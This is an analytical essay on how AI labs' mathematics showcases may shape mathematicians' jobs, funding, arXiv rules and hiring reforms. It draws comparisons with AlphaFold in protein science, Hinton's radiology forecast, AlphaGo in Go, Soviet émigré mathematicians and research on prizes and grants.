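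OpenAI's share is $5 million. The announcements EconoTimes read do not break down the rest, but 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Anthropic also promised $5 million in money, computing and access to Claude. It describes OpenAI's models and computing as additional to OpenAI's $5 million. If both accounts are right, the foundation is providing the remaining $5 million, and the total cash is $15 million minus the value Anthropic puts on its computing and access to Claude.

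The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew from its October release show why such work needs funding. All three failed because of a single sign error. In one paper, the model used +1 where the paper's own convention required −1, so a quantity that should have vanished did not, and the other two papers relied on the same construction. Longer proofs are even harder to absorb. 新智元 quotes Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, as saying on a podcast that he could not get beyond the opening pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

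In the multitask model, the programme would slightly raise the reward for explaining, which is what many critics of the labs want. For an early-career mathematician, the size of the increase depends on whether hiring committees give credit for running a workshop or digesting somebody else's proof. The $15 million would also fund few jobs. In November, Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) announced a separate initiative that costs at most about $580,000 per post. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 26 posts, but the October announcement promised meetings instead.

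The foundation's stated reason for this spending is the rise of AI in mathematics, which covers capability and tool use as well as publicity, so it doesn't establish that the showcases caused the spending. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) attributes a more specific motive to OpenAI in its headline. It also quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

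The pledge is more likely to have started with OpenAI's September results than with the October release. It followed the 372 results by nine days, which fits Euronews' reading, but three organisations probably needed longer than that to agree on a joint programme. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, said that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 open problems, and that staff were discussing how to inform mathematicians so as "to prepare and adapt the field".

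A better argument for linking this money to the choice of demonstration tasks is that open problems create work for mathematicians. A benchmark demonstration produces a score and leaves them nothing to do, while one on open problems produces hundreds of new claims that somebody has to check, explain and connect to earlier work. If the company had tested an equally capable model only on private questions, people using public models would still have created some of this work, but much less of it would have arrived on one day from one source. The $15 million programme is the change in this record most plausibly due to the labs' choice of tasks, and it funds the kind of work that mathematicians say their profession neglects.

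### Posts, students and moves to industry

Figures on jobs and admissions will take longer to reflect the showcases, because universities work to a yearly calendar. US doctoral programmes generally take applications in the winter for the following autumn, so the students who began in autumn 2026 applied before the unit distance result in May. The first full intake to apply after that summer will start in autumn 2027. Departments usually advertise permanent posts in the autumn, after their universities have approved the money, so a drop in adverts in autumn 2026 could reflect budgets settled before most of the results came out.

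Applications and places also measure different things. Suppose a department normally gets 200 applications for 20 doctoral places. If applications fall to 150 and the department still offers 20 places, students have probably changed their minds about mathematics. If it still gets 200 applications but offers only 15 places, the university has probably cut funding. Enrolment could fall in both cases, so it would not reveal the cause on its own. A fall in applications could itself be due to the labs' publicity or to the models' abilities. It would be evidence for the effect of publicity only if it was larger in the branches of mathematics that labs had featured than in others that models handle equally well.

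Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect academic posts to survive. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of positions specifically for mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on something else. Universities also change slowly. Students have had excellent lectures and textbooks online for years and still attend classes in person, so AI tutors may not replace teachers quickly either. Mathematicians could also find work applying mathematics, including to AI safety. Etingof and Gerovitch add that people who leave academia with a mathematics doctorate have historically done well, and that professionals in every field now face the same uncertainty.

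These are reasons to think that departments will continue to exist, but a doctoral student needs to know more than that. An endowed chair protects its holder but does little for someone looking for a three-year temporary post, which a university can decline to renew. The argument from teaching is stronger for US doctoral students, because their teaching assistantships depend more on how many undergraduates take mathematics courses than on how many theorems the department proves.

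Some newly funded posts require an interest in AI. The New York initiative will create more than 120 early-career research positions for what its sponsors call AI-enabled scientific discovery. It covers science in general, and the sponsors present it as a way to strengthen the state's scientific workforce and research capacity. A young mathematician could reasonably conclude that an AI project would improve their chances of getting a job, even if no lab had solved a famous problem.

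Ken Ono left academia for Axiom Math, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has moved to OpenAI. Moves by such well-known mathematicians may influence students more than a statistic would, because they show where some of the most successful people in the field choose to work. But a few cases can't establish whether the showcases increased departures. To find out, one would need to know how many mathematicians of similar standing left for industry in each of the previous few years, when finance and technology companies were already hiring them.

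Demand for mathematical skills outside universities was growing long before 2026. Collas cites studies in which the mathematical sciences accounted for 2.8 million jobs in the United Kingdom in 2010, about 10% of employment, and 4.2 million in 2023, or 13%. In similar French studies, the figure was 2.4 million jobs in 2012 and 3.3 million in 2019. These figures cover everyone whose work depends on mathematics, so research mathematicians are a tiny part of them. The studies may also not all have used the same definitions. Even so, the figures make it risky to attribute a rise in departures to events in the summer of 2026.

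Mathematicians can also earn money from AI companies without leaving their universities. According to Collas, people in the industry report that training models on published papers and online forums worked less well than expected, and that companies had to commission new material from mathematicians. The companies were paying for carefully explained mathematics, which he says universities have never put a price on. If this work pays well, it could increase the reward for explaining mathematics, but the explanations would go to a model first and might never reach other mathematicians.

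### The limit on new papers

The firmest new rule comes from arXiv, the free online archive where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before journal review. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two new papers a month. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, which AI tools have put in doubt. She calls the rule a stopgap while the staff improve their procedures and work out what good practice should be.

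The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. At the earlier rate, the archive would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, over 15,000 fewer than it did. Staff and volunteer moderators also had to handle almost 9,000 requests arising from that month's submissions.

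闻乐 (2026), writing for QbitAI, reports that submissions in the archive's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories roughly doubled overall. The archive's staff complained of thin papers on narrow topics and of "salami papers", made by slicing one piece of work into several. Authors in every subject can use AI to write papers faster, whether or not a lab has featured their subject. The pattern therefore supports Boboris's explanation, widespread use of the tools, and is not evidence that demonstrations in mathematics caused the growth. Some of the growth in the AI category must also come from more people studying AI.

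Avasthi (2026) objects that the rule makes the amount of science that can appear each month depend on how much time moderators have. She argues that someone using AI and automated laboratories can now go from one question to the next in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She also points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit. Her complaint is fair for the fastest researchers, but very few mathematicians work nearly that fast. The limit allows 24 papers a year, while most of the young Sloan Fellows of 2005–2006 had averaged two or fewer.

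For people who do use AI to write many papers, the rule improves the incentives. Splitting one result into three papers now uses up a month and a half of submissions, and a careless paper that moderators reject uses up as much of the allowance as a good one. The rule may affect groups less, because the limit applies to whoever submits the paper. Five regular co-authors could in principle take turns submitting and still post ten papers a month.

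The rule would be a bigger obstacle for a lab that wanted to use the archive for a mass release. Five days after the rule took effect, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to submit them all to the archive. The rule may therefore encourage labs to keep such releases on their own pages, outside the system mathematicians normally use to find and cite papers.

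### Hiring and doctoral examinations

The proposals for hiring and doctoral education would all give less weight to written work. Pal and Park describe two. A summit of mathematicians on the future of the doctorate recommended putting less weight on the dissertation text and more on the defence and other in-person assessments. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed that committees review at most three works by each applicant, and recommended "chalk talks", in which candidates explain technical work at a blackboard.

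Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. They suggest relying more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, both in hiring and in graduate education. Because these activities take place over a long period, it is harder to get through them by memorising an AI proof. They also outline a research laboratory where people think together, use AI carefully and check its output, so that students learn to work with the tools under supervision.

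They argue for new hiring criteria because of what the models can do. They write that a language model can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no help, and that mathematicians would have to adapt even if AI progress stopped immediately. Their paper is dated 5 October, the day before the release of 372 results, so the release did not prompt it. They do say that the business interests of large companies drive much of the development and may differ from the interests of mathematicians, but their argument would be the same if no company had advertised a proof.

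Pal and Park likewise attribute the reforms to cheap and widely available AI, which has weakened the connection between writing a strong paper and understanding the subject. That explanation is convincing, because committees have difficulty judging applicants who may have used AI. A Millennium problem solved by OpenAI with a model that no applicant can use would not add to that difficulty. Publicity may have made committees aware of it sooner than applications alone would have.

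Several imperfect tests can together be as effective as one good test, which supports the variety that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend. In the earlier example from Pal and Park's hiring game, 20 applicants with high potential study deeply and 40 with medium potential write their papers with AI. An interview that catches half of the AI users leaves 20 of them. Recruiters will then hire people with many papers only if they value understanding at 1.2 or more, where rejecting an applicant is worth 1. If a chalk talk then catches half of the remaining AI users, only 10 pass both tests. That means 20 of the 30 applicants who pass understand the field, and recruiters need to value understanding at only 0.9.

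The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent. If people who prepare well for interviews also rehearse a good chalk talk, the second test will screen out fewer of them. The talks also take up the time of senior mathematicians, who would be asked to do more mentoring and oral examining under the same reforms.

The limit of three works deals with a different problem. In the extended version of the game, applicants with high potential may give up deep study because AI lets them produce an exceptionally long list of papers. If a committee reads only three, the others should count for less. But the committee will probably still see the full list on the applicant's CV, and the difference between five papers and 50 is hard to ignore. Departments would have to remove the list from the application to get the full benefit.

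Unlike the limit on submissions, these reforms are recommendations, which each department can adopt or reject. Some mathematicians have gone further on their own. Pal and Park note that some have pledged to work without AI and others oppose hiring people who substitute its output for their own work. A candidate applying to several departments could therefore find that one committee expects experience with AI and another counts it against them.

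## What followed earlier AI demonstrations in other fields

Structural biologists, radiologists and professional Go players have all had longer than mathematicians to react to a machine that matched them, or to a prediction that one soon would. Structural biologists have had since 2020, and the other two groups since 2016. Demand for human work survived in all three cases. In protein science and Go, researchers can partly separate the public demonstration from the later release of a tool, and most of the measurable change in people's work came after the release.

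### Protein structure and a test set by the field

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, so researchers spent half a century trying to predict the shape from that order alone.

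John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded a contest for such predictions in 1994, according to UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold*. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) takes place every two years:

1. Experimenters who have worked out new structures keep them private for the time being.
2. Contestants submit predicted shapes for the same proteins.
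3. The experimenters release their structures, and assessors compare the predictions with them.

The main score, from 0 to 100, reflects the share of amino acids that a prediction places close to their measured positions. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experimental result. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Moult calls the improvement "just astonishing".

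DeepMind chose to work on protein folding, which fits the criteria that Hassabis later described in his Nobel lecture. But in CASP, DeepMind did not choose the proteins or write the scoring rule, and it could not leave out its failures. CASP therefore gave outsiders a fixed list of attempts, which OpenAI's August 2026 results lacked.

DeepMind announced AlphaFold's results in November 2020. Biologists got the tool in July 2021, when the company released the code and about 365,000 predicted protein structures for free. A year later, the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

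### Structural biologists kept experimenting

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures that researchers deposited in a public archive between 2017 and early 2024, and found no decline in experimental work after AlphaFold 2's release. There should have been a decline if a strong solver, or the publicity around one, drives people out of a subject. Leading journals also kept publishing papers about such structures at about the same rate. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

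AlphaFold's predictions made experiments easier. Crystallographers, who work out a protein's structure from the way its crystal scatters X-rays, often start from the known structure of a similar protein. For unusual proteins, they had no such structure until AlphaFold could predict one. By early 2024, crystallographers were starting from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures that had no close match among experimentally determined ones, and for about 10% of the others. These shares cover only projects that started from a known or predicted structure and reported which one they used.

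Hill and Stein also offer a less flattering explanation. Many experts have tenure and may prefer to keep doing the experiments they trained for, even if a prediction would now be enough. The journals' continued interest is only weak evidence against this, because the specialists who referee the papers may share the preference.

A larger change occurred in what other biologists studied. About 8% of the proteins in a curated database already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little information about them. Hill and Stein used these proteins as a comparison group and found that research on the rest increased by 16 to 25% relative to it. For example, if papers on the comparison group rose by 10% and papers on the rest rose by 32%, the relative increase would be 20% (1.32/1.10 = 1.20). This method can't separate new research from attention that moved from one group to the other.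 Early-stage drug research showed no similar shift.

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, reports a much bigger effect on experiments. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of other structural biology, although they published only 2.5% more papers. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* acknowledges that DeepMind supported the study, which Google DeepMind (2025) cites as independent.

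The two studies are hard to reconcile if AlphaFold 2 caused the whole increase. If a fifth of structural biologists adopted it and each submitted 45% more structures as a result, the total would rise by 9%, but Hill and Stein found it flat or only slightly higher. Part of the difference is probably due to busy researchers adopting the tool sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule this out, and Hill and Stein cite work by Yu which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it.

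Yu also found that AlphaFold 2 widened the citation gap between more and less cited researchers. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that lower-ranked universities gained a larger share of protein papers in top journals. Both findings can be true if the strongest researchers at less prestigious universities benefited most. *The impact of research data infrastructures* (2025), an exploratory study, found that papers using the AlphaFold database involved fewer institutions.

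### What eight months can separate

Biologists knew about AlphaFold 2 for eight months before most of them could use it. Almost nobody used its predictions as starting structures in that period, but use rose rapidly afterwards. Access to the tool clearly caused this increase.

The time between the demonstration and the release is too short to show why researchers chose different proteins. They typically took 11 months to go from collecting data to depositing a structure, so anyone who changed topic on hearing of the demonstration would have appeared in the records only after the release. The records do rule out a large loss of experimental work from the demonstration, because they show no decline over the following three years.

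Experimenters are also an imperfect match for mathematicians who prove theorems. The groups that were trying to predict structures are a closer match, since AlphaFold beat them at their own task. Hill and Stein cite a study by Cavalli, which found that such groups hired more computer scientists in response to the first AlphaFold in 2018 if they were led by life scientists. The contest also came to include harder questions. Its latest round covered RNA, proteins bound to other molecules, and molecules that take several shapes, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych and Moult, 2025).

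CASP then lost its funding. The US National Institutes of Health gave it $638,990 in the 2024 budget year, under a grant that ended in May 2025, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. In July 2025, *Science* reported that emergency money from the University of California, Davis, would run out on 8 August and that the two researchers who ran the contest would lose their jobs (copied by boboviz, 2025, into the forum thread *CASP17?*).

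The money ran out almost five years after AlphaFold's demonstration, during a wider disruption of US science funding. The timing fits that disruption better than it fits funders losing interest because AlphaFold had "solved" the problem. The grant paid for the contest, so its end doesn't show what happened to other structural biologists' funding. DeepMind's priorities changed too. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reports that in August 2026 the company broke up the team and moved staff to its Gemini models or to a drug-discovery company. A field that relies on a lab's tool has little influence over how long the lab keeps improving it.

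### Radiology and a forecast that failed

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" (Kawthalkar, *Should I have become a radiologist?*). He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Hinton was making a forecast, with radiology as his example, and did not present a system that could replace a radiologist. The case is therefore a test of whether expectations alone can turn recruits away.

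Radiology was already unpopular with US medical students. Shi, a new trainee writing in about 2015, reported that 1,141 people had applied for 999 training posts, the fewest applicants in 15 years, and that 55 of 166 programmes had not filled their places. If Hinton had spoken two years earlier, many people would probably have blamed him for the slump.

Competition for places instead rose sharply between 2016 and 2018 and then followed no consistent trend, according to *Recent trends in diagnostic radiology application and match rates* (2026). Applicants for the 2018 intake were probably the first who could act on Hinton's advice. Later figures come from APDR, the US association of radiology programme directors:

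| Year of intake | Diagnostic radiology posts | Posts per 100 applicants | Unfilled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 55 | 10 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 64 | 35 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 50 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 57 | 20 |

A higher number in the third column means less competition. Interest weakened until 2020, recovered by 2023 and then weakened again, while the number of posts kept growing. A single forecast from 2016 can't easily explain two changes of direction.

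Applicants for diagnostic radiology fell by 15.5% between the 2023 and 2026 intakes. From 2023 to 2025, they fell by about 12% while applicants for all US medical training posts rose by 4%, so radiology's share of applicants shrank. From 2025 to 2026, radiology applicants fell by 3.8%, less than the 6% fall in medicine as a whole. RT Medical's *Match Day Radiology 2026* suggests that uncertainty about AI may be part of the reason, along with the economics of the specialty. If AI did put these students off, the systems they had seen or used are a more likely cause than a remark made seven years earlier.

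A survey of 401 Canadian medical students and trainees, published in the journal Academic Radiology and described by RT Medical, gives some support for a small effect. Only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty, and 57% reported a slight or moderate influence. These figures measure the strength of the influence but not its direction, so AI may have drawn some students to radiology.

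Employers still want radiologists. US programmes offered a record 1,478 diagnostic and interventional training posts in 2026, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) notes that they filled 97.6% of the diagnostic posts, down from 98.4%. Shi gave average pay as $351,000 in 2015, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives it as $571,000 in 2025. The figures may come from different surveys and aren't adjusted for inflation, but they don't suggest that the profession is dying. In Radiology Business' *Radiology resident thumbs nose at Nobel Prize winner*, the trainee Arjun Byju describes a "historic labor shortage".

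This offers young mathematicians only limited reassurance. Rising pay and a staff shortage may have attracted enough people to radiology to mask the loss of any who stayed away because of Hinton. His audience may also not have believed him. Kawthalkar, then in his third year of training in India, ignored the warning and recalls that few radiologists took AI seriously at the time. If few people believed Hinton's forecast, its effect is a poor guide to what happens when people do believe one, and most of the young mathematicians who answered the MIT survey already thought their prospects had worsened.

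### Go before and after players had the tool

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind picked it because of its standing among AI researchers. In the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016), Hassabis says Go had been "the grand challenge, or holy grail if you like" of AI since a computer beat the world chess champion. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that the Go result showed AI was ready for real scientific problems. DeepMind was thus using the game as a proxy, much as AI labs now use mathematics.

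DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. The match seems to have helped recruitment to Go at first. Officials at the Korea Baduk Association (*baduk* is Korean for Go) reported more enquiries from parents who wanted their children to learn, according to *Lee-AlphaGo match puts go under spotlight*, a news report from the time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games, also credits the publicity with creating new interest.

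Professionals could study AlphaGo's moves after the match, but they could not use the program. Other programs of similar strength became available in 2017, starting with Leela in February and the open-source Leela Zero in October. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used this delay to compare the effects of seeing an AI win and having one to practise with.

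One study analysed nearly 1.4 million moves by 357 Korean professional Go players between 2014 and 2020. For each move, it used Leela Zero to find the best alternative and calculated how much the player's choice reduced the chance of winning. The average reduction was about 3.5 percentage points.

The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly once players had Leela Zero and similar programs, mainly in the first 50 moves of a game. Shin and colleagues think this is because players could see the newer programs' reasoning, such as how they would answer a different move, whereas AlphaGo's games had shown only the moves it played.

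Players doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve. This is evidence that access caused the other players' improvement, although those in military service probably also had less time for ordinary practice. Some of the improvement after October 2017 may also have come from ideas that players had been absorbing since the match.

The improvement was large by historical standards. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, rated 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that quality had been comparatively flat for 66 years before it rose. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the AI's first choice, so players were doing more than memorising answers. Players also departed from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game.

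Openings nevertheless became less varied. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard corner patterns, which they defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board. The four most common patterns accounted for 8–13% of the total before Leela's release, and their share reached 37% afterwards. The chance that two randomly chosen corners contained the same pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

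These findings are consistent because novelty and diversity are different. If every player abandons an old opening for the same new one, play becomes more novel but less diverse. The players can then combine familiar corners into a new whole-board position. The strongest players converged the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of those used by the top tenth of players and 53% of those used by the bottom tenth. Something similar could happen in mathematics if everyone asks the same few models which methods to try.

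### Training and careers in Go

Go professionals now train with AI every day, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time. A contributor to *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* complains that players now review games with programs instead of people, and that conversation between players has suffered. The young mathematicians whose advisers told them to ask an AI describe much the same loss.

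Wider access to strong Go programs has also helped some players. Top professionals used to learn the latest strategies from one another, but now anyone can study with a program stronger than all of them. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) links this access to women's rise in the rankings. In 2022, Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament.

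Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and later said that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He had learned Go as an art. "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he said in an interview quoted by smatovic (2026) in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. Like the doctoral student who plans to leave mathematics, he cared more about the meaning of the work than its pay.

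The best Go players can still earn a great deal. 권 (2026) reports in *바둑으로 110억원 번 신진서 9단, 박정환 꺾고 韓 통산 상금 1위* that Shin Jin-seo's career winnings passed 11 billion won in November 2026, a Korean record. New professionals are also still joining. Japan's Go association, 日本棋院, has announced two for 2027, including the first from Thailand, in *2027年度 冬季採用棋士決定のお知らせ*. But record winnings are little evidence of how an average professional makes a living.

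The main loss was South Korea's only university department of Go, which Myongji University decided to close, ending admissions from 2025. Daum's *Injunction to keep Korea's only Go department rejected* gives financial difficulties and a falling number of players as the reasons. According to the forum thread *Opinion Poll*, the university said the share of Korean adults who play had dropped from 26% to 23%. Daniela Trinks, who opposed the closure, told The Korea Times (2022) that more children had recently taken up the game.

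AlphaGo is unlikely to be the main cause of Go's decline. *Korean go sponsorship in trouble?* (2016), a forum discussion from December of that year, covers reports of declining Go schools, reduced fees for professionals and young people's preference for video games. The discussion is weak evidence of how large the decline was, but it shows that people were worried before players had programs as strong as AlphaGo.

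### How far mathematics resembles these cases

Between March 2016 and 2017, Go players were in much the same position as mathematicians who can read an internal model's proof but can't use the model. Their play barely improved until they had programs of their own. This suggests that mathematicians, too, will learn more from a model they can use than from its published proofs. But the Go studies measure skill, and a demonstration could still affect morale, secrecy or career plans without changing skill. Lee's retirement is one example.

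Mathematics differs most from the other fields in how AI affects the supply of work. Go players can always start a new game, however strong the machines are, and spectators want to watch people compete. Hospitals have new scans to read every day. Structural biologists still need experiments to learn things such as how a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it. But a theorem can be proved for the first time only once, and mathematicians earn most of their credit from first proofs.

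Of the three fields, protein science is the most similar to mathematics as a research field, and its record is the most encouraging. Its AI developer also had the least control over the test and gave researchers the tool soonest. A lab that hopes for the same outcome in mathematics would have to reproduce those conditions as well as the breakthrough.

| | Protein structure | Radiology | Go | Mathematics |
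|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | DeepMind chose the problem, CASP the proteins and scoring | Hinton, as an example in a talk | DeepMind | Mostly the labs; contest organisers at the Olympiad |
| Public event | AlphaFold 2's CASP result, November 2020 | Forecast, November 2016 | AlphaGo's match, March 2016 | Showcases from July 2025 |
| Whether practitioners got the tool | Yes, free after eight months | Gradually, with no single release | Yes, similar programs within about a year | Partly; some showcases used internal models |
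| What followed the event itself | No visible fall in experiments | No visible loss of recruits by 2018 | More interest from beginners, little change in professional play | Lower expectations among young mathematicians, cause unclear |
| What followed access to the tool | Easier experiments, more research on neglected proteins | No clear before-and-after comparison | Better but less varied openings | Heavy use and fear of being overtaken; long-term effects unknown |
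| Demand for human work | Continued | Posts and pay grew | Continued for professionals; Korea's only university department closed | Uncertain for first proofs, more work in checking and explaining |

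## Statistical studies of what redirects researchers

A lab's showcase can put a strong competitor into a subfield, draw attention and money to it, and spread the use of AI. Researchers have studied each of these influences separately, mostly in settings unrelated to AI labs. Sudden competition seriously harmed young mathematicians' careers, and grant money did little to change what established scientists worked on. Three studies from 2026 track mathematics papers as new AI models came out. Output rose greatly, but the rise began before any lab's model had settled a famous open problem.

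### Competition: American mathematicians after 1992

The closest precedent within mathematics is the arrival of Soviet mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. For decades, the Soviet authorities had opened mathematicians' foreign mail and restricted publishing abroad. Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different subjects. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but 0.06 in statistics.

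Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected those already in the field. They assembled the publication records of 29,392 mathematicians who had worked mainly in the United States before 1990. The 336 Soviet mathematicians who settled there averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the established Americans.

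Borjas and Doran sorted each American mathematician's earlier papers into 63 fields and calculated how closely the mix matched the Soviet one. Americans with little overlap serve as the comparison group because they gained few rivals and few useful ideas. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet collapse, so mathematicians had not chosen their fields in anticipation of it. The table compares each group's yearly output in 1992–1999 with a forecast based on how output changed with experience before 1992.

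| Group | Forecast papers a year | Actual papers a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −6% |
| Established Americans and émigrés | 9,482 | 9,246 | −2% |

The forecast was much too low for the least exposed group, so the contrast between groups is more reliable than any single row. The émigrés' papers offset more than half of the overall shortfall, which suggests that they largely replaced American work instead of adding to it. Borjas and Doran point out that the number of research posts hardly changed in those years.

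The harm fell mostly on young mathematicians. Borjas and Doran measured the overlap between a mathematician's research and Soviet research as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. For mathematicians in their first ten years of publishing, a score of 1 tripled the chance that they would stop publishing for good in any given year, compared with a score of 0. The study found no clear effect for those with at least 20 years' experience. A perfect match is an extreme case, but by the same formula a score of 0.3 still raises a young mathematician's chance by 39%. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institutions if their department later hired an émigré.

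Some Americans welcomed the Soviet émigrés. Persi Diaconis of Harvard found that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on a kind of problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Yet the most exposed Americans produced about a fifth fewer papers in the most-cited tenth. Those who wrote papers with émigrés had no such decline, though they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

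AI could do similar harm to young mathematicians in subfields that it handles well. The main reason for doubt is that AI would compete for problems, journal space and attention, but would not fill university posts. Borjas and Doran tried to separate competition for jobs from competition over ideas by comparing 26 countries. Exposed mathematicians lost more output where more émigrés settled, and also where mathematicians competed more in international journals. AI would bring only competition over ideas, and the evidence that this kind reduces output is thin. The strongest results come from ten countries, and the journal effect cannot be distinguished from zero on one of the three measures of overlap. The harm from AI could therefore be much smaller than the American figures suggest, unless universities respond to AI by creating fewer posts.

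This precedent supports capability more than publicity as an explanation. Soviet mathematicians displaced Americans by doing good work in the same subjects, without anyone having to select showpieces for them. Borjas and Doran did not test whether the Americans changed topic, so some of the missing papers may reflect time spent learning a new subject.

### Attention: topics that win prizes

Publicity could also attract people to a subject. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied prizes, a form of publicity that scientists themselves control. They linked 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it.

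Researchers compared each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had won no prize. The matched topics had grown at the same pace for the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers. Within a year of the prize, the two groups' growth diverged. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched ones and attracting 37% more new entrants. Nearly half of the entrants were publishing for the first time. These are averages, and about 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matched group.

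Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal. Prize committees may reward topics that insiders already consider promising, before paper counts show any growth. Matching topics on past growth can't correct for this, so the prize itself probably accounts for less than the full 40%.

If a showcase works like a prize, an AI proof in graph theory would bring students into graph theory. Topics grew most after prizes for recent work and prizes specific to one discipline, and an announcement of a new theorem resembles both. But a prize usually honours a person who has opened up a topic and left plenty for others to do, whereas students who see a machine solve a problem may reasonably fear that it will solve the next one too. Jin and colleagues cite an older argument by Zuckerman that even a prize can signal that the best opportunities in a topic have gone. Prizes did not have that effect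 on average, but it is more plausible when the problem was solved by a model that anyone may soon be able to use.

### Money: the price of a new topic

Grant money does not seem to explain why prizewinning topics grew. Jin and colleagues checked this for 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The prizewinning topics had received no more grants than the matched topics before the prize, and their funding stayed flat afterwards.

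One likely reason is that it takes a lot of money to get established scientists to change topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the NIH offered money for work on particular topics. According to ACSH, a science advocacy group, the data cover 2002 to 2009, and Myers judged how far a scientist would have to move by comparing the wording of their earlier abstracts with that of the call for applications. If scientists apply for distant topics only when the grants are much larger, the extra money indicates how reluctant they are to switch. For part of the analysis, Myers used a comparison group of applications sent to the same institute and the same kind of review panel in the same year.

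According to the published abstract, even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of money. The earlier 2018 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a "qualitatively small" change at four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Writing for LSE (2019), Myers estimated that scientists would expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant. These figures measure change in different ways and predate the final paper, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

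If redirecting an established mathematician costs $4 million, as it does for a biomedical researcher, the $15 million programme that the Simons Foundation announced with OpenAI and Anthropic would redirect fewer than four. At that price, money connected with the labs is unlikely to steer many established mathematicians. They may well cost less to redirect, since few of them have a laboratory to re-equip or specialised staff to retrain.

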